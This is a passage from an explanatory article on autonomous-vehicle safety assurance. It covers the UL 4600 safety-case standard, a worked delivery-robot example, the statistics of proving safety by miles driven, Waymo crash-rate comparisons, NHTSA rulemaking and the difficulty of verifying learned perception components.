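The second edition followed on 15 March 2022. Koopman describes a thorough clean-up of safety-case terms and structure, and a more substantive role for the independent assessor, in *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022) and an earlier post on the new edition. Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) also lists revised requirements for hazards, sensors and object tracking. Under a new requirement, an authorised operator or occupant must be able to get out safely on demand, without conditions.

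UL had meanwhile started on a separate standard for heavy trucks, UL 4600-2. Committee members then decided that automated trucks and cars were too similar to justify two documents, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, and UL merged the two committees. The third edition, of 17 March 2023, extended the scope to trucks. The revision did this by adding trucking examples, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), and lengthened the document by only ten pages.

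Two of the main catalogues list no fourth edition of UL 4600. The ANSI shop labels the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), "Most recent", and as of August 2026 the last entry in GlobalSpec's document history was from March 2023. UL had expected to revise the standard about once a year. The slower pace spares companies from rewriting their safety cases, but the published list may not include lessons from several years of driverless operation.

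Some companies use the standard. UL Standards & Engagement reports that Gatik, which makes deliveries for Walmart and other large companies, bases its safety case framework on UL 4600. This account comes from the standard's publisher and one of its users, and it does not show whether using the standard has made Gatik's trucks safer.

### The item and its operational design domain

A UL 4600 safety case covers an "item", which can be more than a vehicle. UL (2023) explains in the third edition's scope that safety may also rely on infrastructure, services and support processes, so the item includes whatever materially affects safety. For a delivery robot, the item might include the charging station, the remote computer that plans routes and the staff who clean the cameras.

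The wider boundary helps engineers catch hazards that start outside the vehicle. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a line of robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert on another street had overloaded the mobile phone network. Engineers who examined only the car might not have asked what happens when 20 cars lose their connection at once.

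The maker also defines the item's operational design domain, and UL 4600 does not assume conditions there are orderly. In one of UL's examples, a car is the first to enter a farm field used for overflow parking. The field has cows and hay bales but no lane markings, and nobody is there to direct the car. Another example is a crowd at a fire, with hoses across the road and injured people trying to hail a driverless taxi.

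A maker can exclude places like the farm field from the operational design domain instead of building a car that can handle them, but it then has to argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of excluding unpaved roads without lane markings. Maps and a virtual boundary can keep the car off most of them, but the maker also has to show that it can quickly identify roads being repaved, which may carry traffic for a while without markings.

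### From hazards to assessment

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes chapters 5 to 17 as the core of UL 4600. These chapters set out the content of the safety case. Chapter 5 covers the safety case itself, and chapter 6 covers hazards and risk. The maker must keep a hazard log, which records each hazard and what the maker has done about it, but can use any reasonable method to find the hazards.

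Chapter 7 covers people who ride in the vehicle or meet it on the road. Chapter 8 covers the autonomy functions, which sense the surroundings and decide what to do, often using machine learning. The robot's maker, for example, would have to consider that a low sun could make the camera's pictures misleading.

Chapter 9 covers software and systems engineering but does not require a particular design process. A maker need not follow the V-model, for example, in which each stage of design has a matching stage of testing. The work also does not have to follow the order of the chapters.

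Chapter 10 is about dependability, meaning how well the item keeps working or copes when something fails. Chapters 11 to 14 cover data and networks, testing, bought-in components and tools, and the product's lifecycle. The lifecycle runs from design to retirement, so a maker has to consider software updates as well as the first release. Chapter 15 covers maintenance, and a robot maker might use it to decide who checks the brakes and how often.

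Chapter 16 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that can show when a claim is no longer true. Chapter 17 covers assessment, first by the development team and then by someone independent of it.

A maker can use work done under other standards to support a UL 4600 safety case. Koopman describes UL 4600 as an umbrella, and most teams will use the car industry's functional safety standard or its American military counterpart under it. For example, a robot maker could apply IEC 61508 to its brake electronics and cite the results as evidence for a claim about stopping. UL 4600 then requires the maker to explain what those results contribute to the safety of the whole item.

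### Prompt elements

Each chapter consists of numbered clauses. Each clause states a requirement and then lists prompt elements, the topics a developer should consider in meeting it. Prompt elements have four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. Ratiu and colleagues count pitfalls, which warn of known mistakes, as a fifth kind.

The grade determines how freely a developer can leave a topic out. In outline:

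- A mandatory prompt always applies, and the developer has to address it.
- A developer can set aside a required prompt only if it cannot apply to the item. A robot that carries no passengers has no need to let them out.
- Highly recommended prompts describe good practice, and a developer who departs from one should have a reason that an assessor can examine.
- Recommended prompts are suggestions, and a developer can decline them.

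Ratiu and colleagues cite clause 14.6.2, which obliges the maker to reduce the risks of software updates. Under prompt 14.6.2.2, which is required, the maker considers whether an update also changes the safety performance indicators. They also cite prompt 5.6.1.3, on using measurements to evaluate a company's safety culture, which is only highly recommended. In these examples, the final number matches the grade, with 2 for required and 3 for highly recommended.

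Anyone can read a full set of prompts in Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), a draft that Koopman uploaded to the Internet Archive with UL's permission. According to its catalogue entry, the vast majority of the content is identical to the first edition. Because it is a draft and UL has revised the standard twice since then, a developer who wants to claim conformance needs the current text.

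Koopman says people see how thick the document is and assume they have to do everything in it, when "you only have to do the stuff that matters." A developer still has to consider a topic before deciding that it doesn't matter. Similarly, under UL's scope text, the item does not have to give full service in every listed situation, but the maker has to consider all the prompts and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them.

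The lists are also incomplete, and UL expects design teams to add their own topics. A team could answer every prompt and still miss a hazard specific to its robot, such as children trying to ride on the lid.

### What the standard leaves out

In UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories set no pass or fail criteria, no acceptable level of risk, and no requirements for ethical decisions about when to release a product. According to the third edition's scope, how much risk society should accept is a legal and policy question, and how to compare different kinds of harm is an ethical one.

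UL 4600 leaves the maker to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen quote the standard's definition of "safe" as an acceptable remaining risk for the item "as defined by the safety case", which the maker writes. One robot maker might accept one injury per 100,000 hours of operation while another accepts one per 10,000 hours, and both could write a complete and orderly argument. An assessor can object that the second maker has justified its limit badly, but UL 4600 sets no numerical limit that would settle the disagreement.

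The drafters had good reason to hesitate over setting a numerical limit on injuries, because a committee of carmakers, insurers and engineers has no obvious authority to decide how many a town should tolerate. But if no regulator sets a limit either, the company that wants to sell the robot decides.

UL also left out most questions about human supervision. Suppose a vehicle gives a human driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control. UL 4600 covers whether the driver gets the full ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is long enough or whether the driver is qualified. A company that relies on remote operators to take over a robot in difficulty needs other evidence that they can do so safely.

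Other standards cover battery design, seat belts, sharp edges and most details of cybersecurity. UL expected later standards to adapt UL 4600 to particular products, and a committee on delivery robots could write one that adds some of the thresholds UL 4600 lacks.

Conformance also does not earn a company a special certification. Koopman said the process ends when the independent assessor signs off, and that the company may never announce it. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for a good safety case. In a statement quoted by The Robot Report, it adds that a safety case is only one of many parts of safety assurance.

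### Risk for the whole item

Carmakers already had two international standards for parts of the same problem. ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and ISO 21448 covers the dangers a vehicle can pose even when nothing has broken. Koopman and Widen compare the definitions in both with those in UL 4600.

Under ISO 26262, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, and a hazard is a possible source of injury from malfunctioning behaviour. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and whether someone could control the vehicle in time. The ratings determine how much they must do to reduce the risk. A failed wheel sensor on the delivery robot would fit this method well. Controllability is harder to rate when the vehicle has no driver.

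ISO 21448 keeps the same definition of safety but adds hazards from incomplete specifications and technical limits. One example is a robot that fails to recognise a child in a Halloween costume. Developers look for such situations before release, correct what they find, and try to reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations.

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of danger | Malfunctions | Gaps in the specification and technical limits | Any source, including support systems |
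| Losses that count | Injury to people | Injury to people | Also harm to animals, property and the environment |
| Meaning of "safe" | No unreasonable risk from malfunctions | No unreasonable risk from those gaps and limits | Acceptable risk for the whole item, as the safety case defines it |
| Assumption at release | The vehicle is safe | Developers have found and dealt with enough of the dangerous situations | Substantial uncertainty may remain, so monitoring continues |

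The largest practical difference is in how the risks add up. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers using ISO 26262 tend to examine one hazard at a time and consider the vehicle safe once no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk. The standard does not explicitly require them to work out the risk of the whole vehicle. Under UL 4600, the maker has to argue that the item's overall risk is acceptable. Prompt 6.1.1.3.a highly recommends adding up the individual risks:

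total risk = sum over all hazards of (how often the loss occurs × how severe it is)

Suppose a robot maker has identified 200 hazards, each of which would injure someone once in 10 million hours. The maker may reasonably consider each hazard tolerable on its own, but together they would injure someone once in 50,000 hours. A fleet of 40 robots, each working 2,500 hours a year, would injure two people a year. If the maker's limit for the whole robot is one injury per 100,000 hours, the robot fails to meet it.

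The total is still only as good as the list of hazards. Koopman and Widen warn that a vehicle on public roads may face a very large number of extremely rare hazards. If 10,000 kinds of event each injured someone once in a billion hours, together they would reach the limit of one injury per 100,000 hours. No team will think of all 10,000 before release. ISO 21448 allows for later improvement but assumes the vehicle is already safe enough when the first customers get it. UL 4600 allows for more uncertainty at that point and requires monitoring in the field.

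Koopman was the lead contributor to UL 4600 and so has an interest in this comparison, but Koopman and Widen also criticize the standard. They point out that total harm can fall while harm to one group rises. They give the example of a technology that halves road deaths overall but doubles pedestrian deaths, which many people would reject. They also describe robotaxis that stopped for safety and then got in the way of emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference by robotaxis, none of which had definitely harmed anyone.

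They propose defining a product as acceptably safe if it meets a set of constraints. One would limit total risk, and others could protect particular groups or require the vehicle to obey traffic law. An assessor could then reject a robot that had a low injury rate but kept blocking ambulances.

### A delivery robot crosses a road

An invented example shows how these pieces fit together. A company runs 40 delivery robots in one town. They work on pavements in daylight, below 6 km/h and without snow, and they cross roads up to 7 metres wide with a speed limit of 50 km/h. The company accepts one injury per 100,000 hours in total and allots half of that to road crossings. Part of its safety case looks like this:

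- Top claim: The robot is acceptably safe for delivering parcels in this town, within its operational design domain.
  - Claim: Road crossings injure no more than one person per 200,000 hours.
    - Claim: The robot leaves the kerb only when it can reach the other side before any vehicle arrives.
      - Claim: It crosses in 5.6 seconds or less. Evidence: timed crossings with a full load.
      - Claim: It detects approaching vehicles at 106 metres or more. Evidence: 3,000 staged approaches on a test road, with no misses.
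    - Claim: The robot does not work in snow. Evidence: a forecast check before every trip.

The argument has to explain where these numbers come from. The robot is 0.7 metres long, so it travels 7.7 metres before its back end has cleared the road. At 6 km/h this takes 4.6 seconds, and the robot needs another second to get moving. The company adds a margin of 2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second:

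detection distance = car speed × (crossing time + margin) = 13.9 × 7.6 ≈ 106 m

An assessor can challenge a particular step when the reasoning is set out like this. For example, the calculation assumes that drivers keep to the speed limit. For a car at 70 km/h the distance is about 148 metres, so the company should either measure how fast people drive on these roads or test the sensors at a longer range.

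The evidence is also too weak to support the claim above it. With no misses in 3,000 independent approaches, the company can be 95% confident that the robot misses fewer than about one vehicle in 1,000. If a robot encounters an approaching vehicle at a crossing once an hour, it might still pull out in front of one every 1,000 hours. To meet the limit of one injury per 200,000 hours, no more than one in 200 of these mistakes can injure somebody. Nothing in the safety case shows that drivers nearly always brake in time, so it needs either another claim with its own evidence or many more tests.

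The snow claim relies on keeping the robot indoors when the forecast is bad, so it doesn't cover snow that nobody forecast. This gap is easy to miss without a prompt about snow. UL's own example is a car whose operational design domain excludes snow. The maker still has to deal with unforecast snow, and argues that the car can stop in its lane and that such snow is very rare where the car operates.

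The delivery company has a similar rule that a robot stops and calls for help when snow blocks its sensors. This works well on the pavement, but a robot that stops in the middle of a road is a low, stationary object in front of drivers who also cannot see well. No claim in the safety case covers a robot that is already crossing when the snow begins.

The company can estimate how often this will happen. Each robot makes six crossings an hour and spends about 34 seconds of that hour in the road, just under 1% of its time. If unforecast snow blocks the sensors of all 40 robots five times a year, about two robots a year will stop in front of traffic, which is too many for the company to dismiss as negligible.

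It could change the rule so that a robot that has left the kerb finishes crossing, along a path it has already checked, unless something is directly in front of it. The safety case would then need a new claim that the robot can reach the far kerb with its long-range sensors blocked. For evidence, engineers could cover the sensors at different points in a crossing and record where the robot ends up. They would also need to check that the robot can still detect a person at close range in snow, because the new rule keeps it moving when the old one would have stopped it.

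The 3,000 staged approaches could also have a gap. UL 4600 covers incomplete or biased data, including data for training and testing. Koopman and Widen give the example of a system trained on data with too few people in yellow clothing, which might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow even as a person. Cyclists often wear yellow jackets. If none of the 3,000 approaches included a cyclist in yellow, the perfect score gives the company little reason to think that the robot will wait for one. The company can run more tests with yellow jackets, but UL 4600 does not specify how many would be enough. The company has to argue for a number, and the assessor has to decide whether to accept it.

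## The case for judging by measured performance

Under the third approach, the delivery robot passes if it injures fewer people than human couriers do over enough hours of operation, so nobody has to decide how many yellow jackets to include in the tests.

Supporters point out that crashes are what everyone wants to prevent. If a classifier misses ten people in 1,000 photographs, testers can't tell how many collisions will follow, because that also depends on the brakes, the weather, other road users and what the robot does next. A record on the road reflects all of these factors, and people can read it without a theory of how the software works. It also covers fog that causes both the planner and its monitor to fail, and the thousands of rare hazards that no engineer entered in a hazard log.

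A comparison with people also supplies the numerical limit that UL 4600 lacks. Every company would face the same limit, and outsiders could check the result from records of crashes and miles driven. Researchers already judge car safety features this way. For example, automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half, according to Waymo, an Alphabet company that operates driverless taxis.

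### How many miles are enough

Suppose a product fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, a tester needs so many clean trials that a product failing at rate p would manage them only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

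The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. This rule gave the limit on the delivery robot's miss rate from 3,000 staged approaches.

The formula also works for driving if each mile counts as a trial. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied it in *Driving to Safety* to a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

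3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required test distance of about 275 million miles. The fatality rate used to calculate that distance has changed little. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, which gives a required distance of 214 to 272 million miles.

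Those distances assume no deaths. With one death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to reach the same confidence, and with two, about 578 million. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would usually fail the test, because it has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

More common harms need much less driving. Waymo publishes human crash rates for the streets where it operates, and the formula converts them into distances:

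| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (RAND's national rate) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A small company has a harder time collecting enough evidence. The delivery firm with a limit of one injury per 100,000 hours would need 300,000 hours without an injury to show that it meets the limit. Its 40 robots, each working 2,500 hours a year, would take three years to reach that total, and they would be on the pavement all that time without proof that they meet the limit.

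### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the best-documented safety record. Since 2021, an NHTSA Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, so researchers can calculate a crash rate for it but not for its competitors.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles driven through January 2025. It sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 87% to 99%. Waymo also had 91% fewer intersection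 collisions with an airbag deployment (interval 76% to 98%). No type showed a statistically significant increase.

Waymo's own page applies the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. These are its figures for injury crashes of selected types:

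| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Chance could easily have produced one or eight instead of three, so the true reduction could be about 85% to 99%. Waymo takes each crash's severity from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time, so the count could also rise later. A few more serious crashes would still leave a large reduction.

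Waymo employs the people who do these calculations. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS researchers took the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and crashes that happened with the automation off. They then judged from each description whether an ordinary driver would have reported the crash to the police. For example, they counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left.

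Of the 736 remaining crashes, 22% qualified. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same four cities. Treating the 64 crashes as a random count gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% for that reduction. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag reports that the researchers had only about 555,000 miles of data there. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly.

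IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 80% in an earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). All of these studies use Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so they would share any error in that data. NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports look inconsistent.

Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo does not publish deaths separately. RAND's rate also counts people killed on all roads, including freeways, whereas Waymo's comparison counts vehicles in crashes on city streets. The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries is strong. It is reasonable to infer from the serious crashes that they also cause fewer deaths, but nobody has measured this.

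### Choosing the human baseline

A comparison with human drivers depends on a sound estimate of how often people crash. Waymo calculates this rate from police crash records and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Because people crash more often in dense districts, it then weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there.

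Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes. It uses a federal estimate that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one. This correction favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

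The comparison also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is no worse than those drivers, but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with one crash in 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

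Tesla's statistics for "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision, show how a poor baseline can mislead. Tesla executives have said the system is up to ten times safer than human drivers. According to *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, researchers found that the company compared its own airbag crashes with a national rate that includes much milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is older and has fewer safety features. The first mistake alone can make a large difference. On Waymo's figures, comparing an average human driver's airbag crashes with everyone else's injury crashes would make that driver look 57% safer than average.

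Careful researchers can still get very different answers. IIHS found that Waymo had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The figures cover different periods and different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable. If a regulator required a 50% reduction, Waymo would pass in San Francisco by its own figure but fail by the IIHS one. Using crash rates for approval therefore requires a committee or an agency to define beforehand which crashes count, just as one must define a safety test for toasters.

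Some critics think the average driver is the wrong standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It does use a model of an attentive driver in its simulations. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also used insurance claims to compare Waymo with a different, stricter baseline, human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than all drivers, so newer cars explain little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

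Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, objects to setting the standard too high. In a statement in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he said that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record. Choosing the average driver or a better one as the standard is the same decision about tolerable risk that UL left out of UL 4600. Crash data can show which standard a fleet meets but can't determine which one a city should want.

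### What a crash record leaves out

A good safety record applies only to the conditions in which the fleet earned it. Waymo's comparison includes almost no driving in snow, because the cities it covers get very little. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The comparison also leaves out Waymo's limited freeway driving. The company recently suspended freeway operations and recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and a regulator who had read only the figures for city streets would have had no warning of this. The comparison pools miles from every version of the software, so it is unclear how much the old miles should count after an update.

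Some failures do not appear in a crash count. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and driverless cars from several companies have got in the way of emergency crews. If a car passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing, nobody is hurt and the crash rate stays the same. Cars may do this very many times before one injures a child, and by then they will have been driving with the fault for a long time.

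A lower total can also hide a higher risk for one group, as Koopman and Widen warn. Waymo's record shows no sign of this for the groups it separates, since injuries fell sharply for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The results are less clear for smaller categories. For example, Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with an expected 13 for human drivers, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The published categories also do not separate children from adults, the distinction that matters for school buses.

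People in other cars benefit less than pedestrians do. According to *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS paper, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Approval by results would count both kinds of crash, whoever was at fault. This is an advantage because a car that brakes hard for plastic bags would cause crashes that police would often blame on the driver behind.

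Driverless cars are sometimes empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but this cannot explain much of the improvement in safety. Waymo says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

For companies that do not publish mileage, researchers can compare only the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that reports to NHTSA. If a fleet halves its crashes overall but cuts intersection crashes by 90%, the share at intersections might fall from 40% to 8%. But that share would also fall if intersection crashes held steady while all other crashes doubled, so the method cannot identify a dangerous company. The simplest remedy is to make every company report its miles. IIHS also wants better federal data, partly because its researchers had to read the crash descriptions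 one by one, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Evidence before the first driverless mile

A weakness of requiring measured performance for approval is that a new product has no record. A fleet would have to drive millions of miles among the public before anyone knew whether it should be on the road. Waymo says it uses internal tests and a safety case to decide whether a software version is ready. It later uses crash data to check that process, but says its crash comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

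One reply from defenders of the approach is that delaying release also leads to deaths. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This supports early release only if the cars are in fact better than human drivers, which someone still has to establish beforehand.

Simulation can supply some of the missing evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each human driver with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes people cause, many of which involve speeding or alcohol. But a set of human crashes is unlikely to include mistakes that people seldom make, so the software could pass this test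 and still mishandle a row of traffic cones.

Testing in simulation costs little, and the zero-failure formula applies to it, but the formula limits the failure rate only within the simulated world. If a robot completes 3 million simulated crossings without a failure, its failure rate in the simulator is very probably below one in a million. But suppose the simulator leaves out a situation that comes up once in 10,000 real crossings, and the robot always fails in it. The real failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, which is 100 times that limit, and more simulated crossings would not reveal the problem.

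Engineers therefore need evidence about the simulator itself. ISO/PAS 34506 gives companies and regulators a common method for judging simulators, Highways News reported in November 2026 in *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. An assessor looks at how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how the company uses it. New United Nations rules for automated driving already require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that the test environments are credible.

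On a closed track, testers can stage situations that are rare or dangerous on the road. If a car stops for a dummy child in 300 runs out of 300, the formula gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1% for that dummy on that track. Testers still have to choose the scenarios, and NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it is researching objective ways to do so. It is also studying tests that mix virtual and physical objects, so a real car could brake for a simulated pedestrian in its sensor data. In addition, it is studying independent trip recorders, which could be used to check a company's account of what happened on the road.

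Staged release limits the harm while a record builds up. A regulator could admit a small fleet, wait for evidence on the common kinds of crash, and then allow more cars. In 5 million miles on the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers would have about eight crashes in which an airbag deployed. A fleet with three or fewer would have shown a lower rate at 95% confidence, long before it had driven enough miles to compare death rates. The method relies on minor crashes being a fair guide to serious ones. A car that avoids most small collisions but occasionally fails to detect a lorry at 60 miles an hour would pass the early stages.

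The regulator also has to guard against fleets passing by luck. At 95% confidence, a fleet no better than human drivers has up to a one-in-20 chance of passing. If ten such fleets apply, the chance that at least one passes is up to about 40%.

NHTSA has taken a step of this kind with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a temporary exemption that lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years, under oversight that the agency can adjust. The cap is high for a trial. If 2,500 cars each drove 40,000 miles in a year, they would cover 100 million miles. Over that distance, on streets like those where Waymo operates, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would be in about 21 crashes with a serious injury or death. Regulators would learn a lot from that year,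 but they would need to check the data every month or so to act on it in time.

### Federal rules for driving behaviour

Problems around school buses and construction zones have pushed NHTSA towards rules about how automated vehicles drive. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described the plan in a Bloomberg interview, which Claims Journal carried on 16 July as *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether their vehicles meet the requirements. He also called on companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews and said NHTSA would meet developers about it.

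According to the project's official entry on an Office of Management and Budget website, the tests should be objective, practicable and repeatable. NHTSA has little choice, because the 1966 law requires objective standards and manufacturers certify their cars before any crash record exists. The tests would therefore resemble the garage door rule more than approval by crash rate. For example, a car might have to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, at a set distance and speed, and any competent tester could judge whether it passed.

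Such a rule would have the same weakness as every fixed test of a learned component, since a car that stops for the test bus may not stop for one painted differently. According to the entry, NHTSA also plans to choose measurements that predict and track safety outcomes for each competency, which would partly address this weakness. If cars that pass the school bus test keep driving past real school buses, the agency would have evidence that the test is poor and could change it.

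The work is at an early stage. The entry lists it as "prerule" and gives October 2026 as the date for an advance notice, in which the agency asks for comments before proposing a rule. On 3 September the department published a national strategy in which it promises the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the strategy creates no binding obligations and that NHTSA was still drafting the notice. October has passed, and news coverage up to early December does not mention that the notice was published.

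NHTSA is also paying for a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards. If it began in 2026, it would finish in 2029, but Morrison wants the final requirements in place before President Trump's term ends in January of that year.

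## What to audit a learned component against

A driving test or crash record covers the whole vehicle, but much of the vehicle's behaviour depends on learned components, such as the one that detects pedestrians in camera images. Engineers disagree about whether anyone can check such a component separately, because nobody fully specified what it should do.

### Whether there is anything to check

Sceptics argue that verification means comparing software with its specification. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, describe the lack of a complete specification as a major obstacle to using ISO 26262. The standard implicitly assumes that engineers have specified every function. If they cannot do that for perception, they cannot fully verify it, and any test of it will be incomplete.

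*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". A car has to recognise human categories such as "pedestrian", which people use easily without a rule. It is unclear whether that category includes someone on a skateboard, a child in a pushchair or a person pushing a bicycle, and anyone who writes a rule will eventually find a case it leaves out.

The paper rejects the labelled training photographs as the specification, though a developer might offer them as one. Training makes the model fit those photographs as far as the learning method allows, so a good fit shows only that the training worked.

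The same paper still recommends learned components for perception. It proposes relaxing the demand for a complete specification and requiring a specification of the training data instead. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) develops the idea. The developer states what the data must contain, and a checker compares the data with that statement. The data should cover the full range of inputs, with more examples where a mistake would be more dangerous. For example, children stepping out between parked cars would make up a larger share of the photographs than they do of ordinary traffic.

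Partial rules can help too. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) describes research in which rules capture part of a human category and examples supply the rest. For instance, a tester who has not defined "pedestrian" can still check that a detected pedestrian does not vanish between two video frames. The paper also cites an analysis which found that 70% of the ISO 26262 software techniques it examined could apply to learned components, directly or after adaptation. However, the analysis did not assess how well those techniques catch the new kinds of failure.

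*Safety*, a chapter in an online textbook on machine learning products, instead treats every model as an unreliable component and considers whether the system stays safe when the model is wrong. A conventional monitor can keep the system safe if a simple sensor can measure the hazard. Otherwise, the auditor still needs to know how often and in what circumstances the model fails.

An auditor can therefore examine the safety requirements, the data, the training records, the test results and the limits on use, but none of these replaces the missing specification. Somebody has to decide that the list of required data is long enough, and that list can omit the same situations that a written rule can.

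### What UL 4600 asks about perception

In UL 4600, clauses 8.3 to 8.5 deal with sensing, perception and machine learning. Hoss and colleagues reviewed these clauses in the voting version. Under clause 8.4.1, the maker has to show that perception performs acceptably. The evidence must include at least two measurements:

- The false-negative rate measures how often the system misses an object that is there.
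- The false-positive rate measures how often it reports an object that is not there.

An assessor needs to know both how often a detector misses pedestrians and how often it reports pedestrians who aren't there. A detector that reported a pedestrian everywhere would never miss one, but the car would never move. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error, while increasing the other, by changing the confidence score required to report a pedestrian. The maker can add other relevant measurements.

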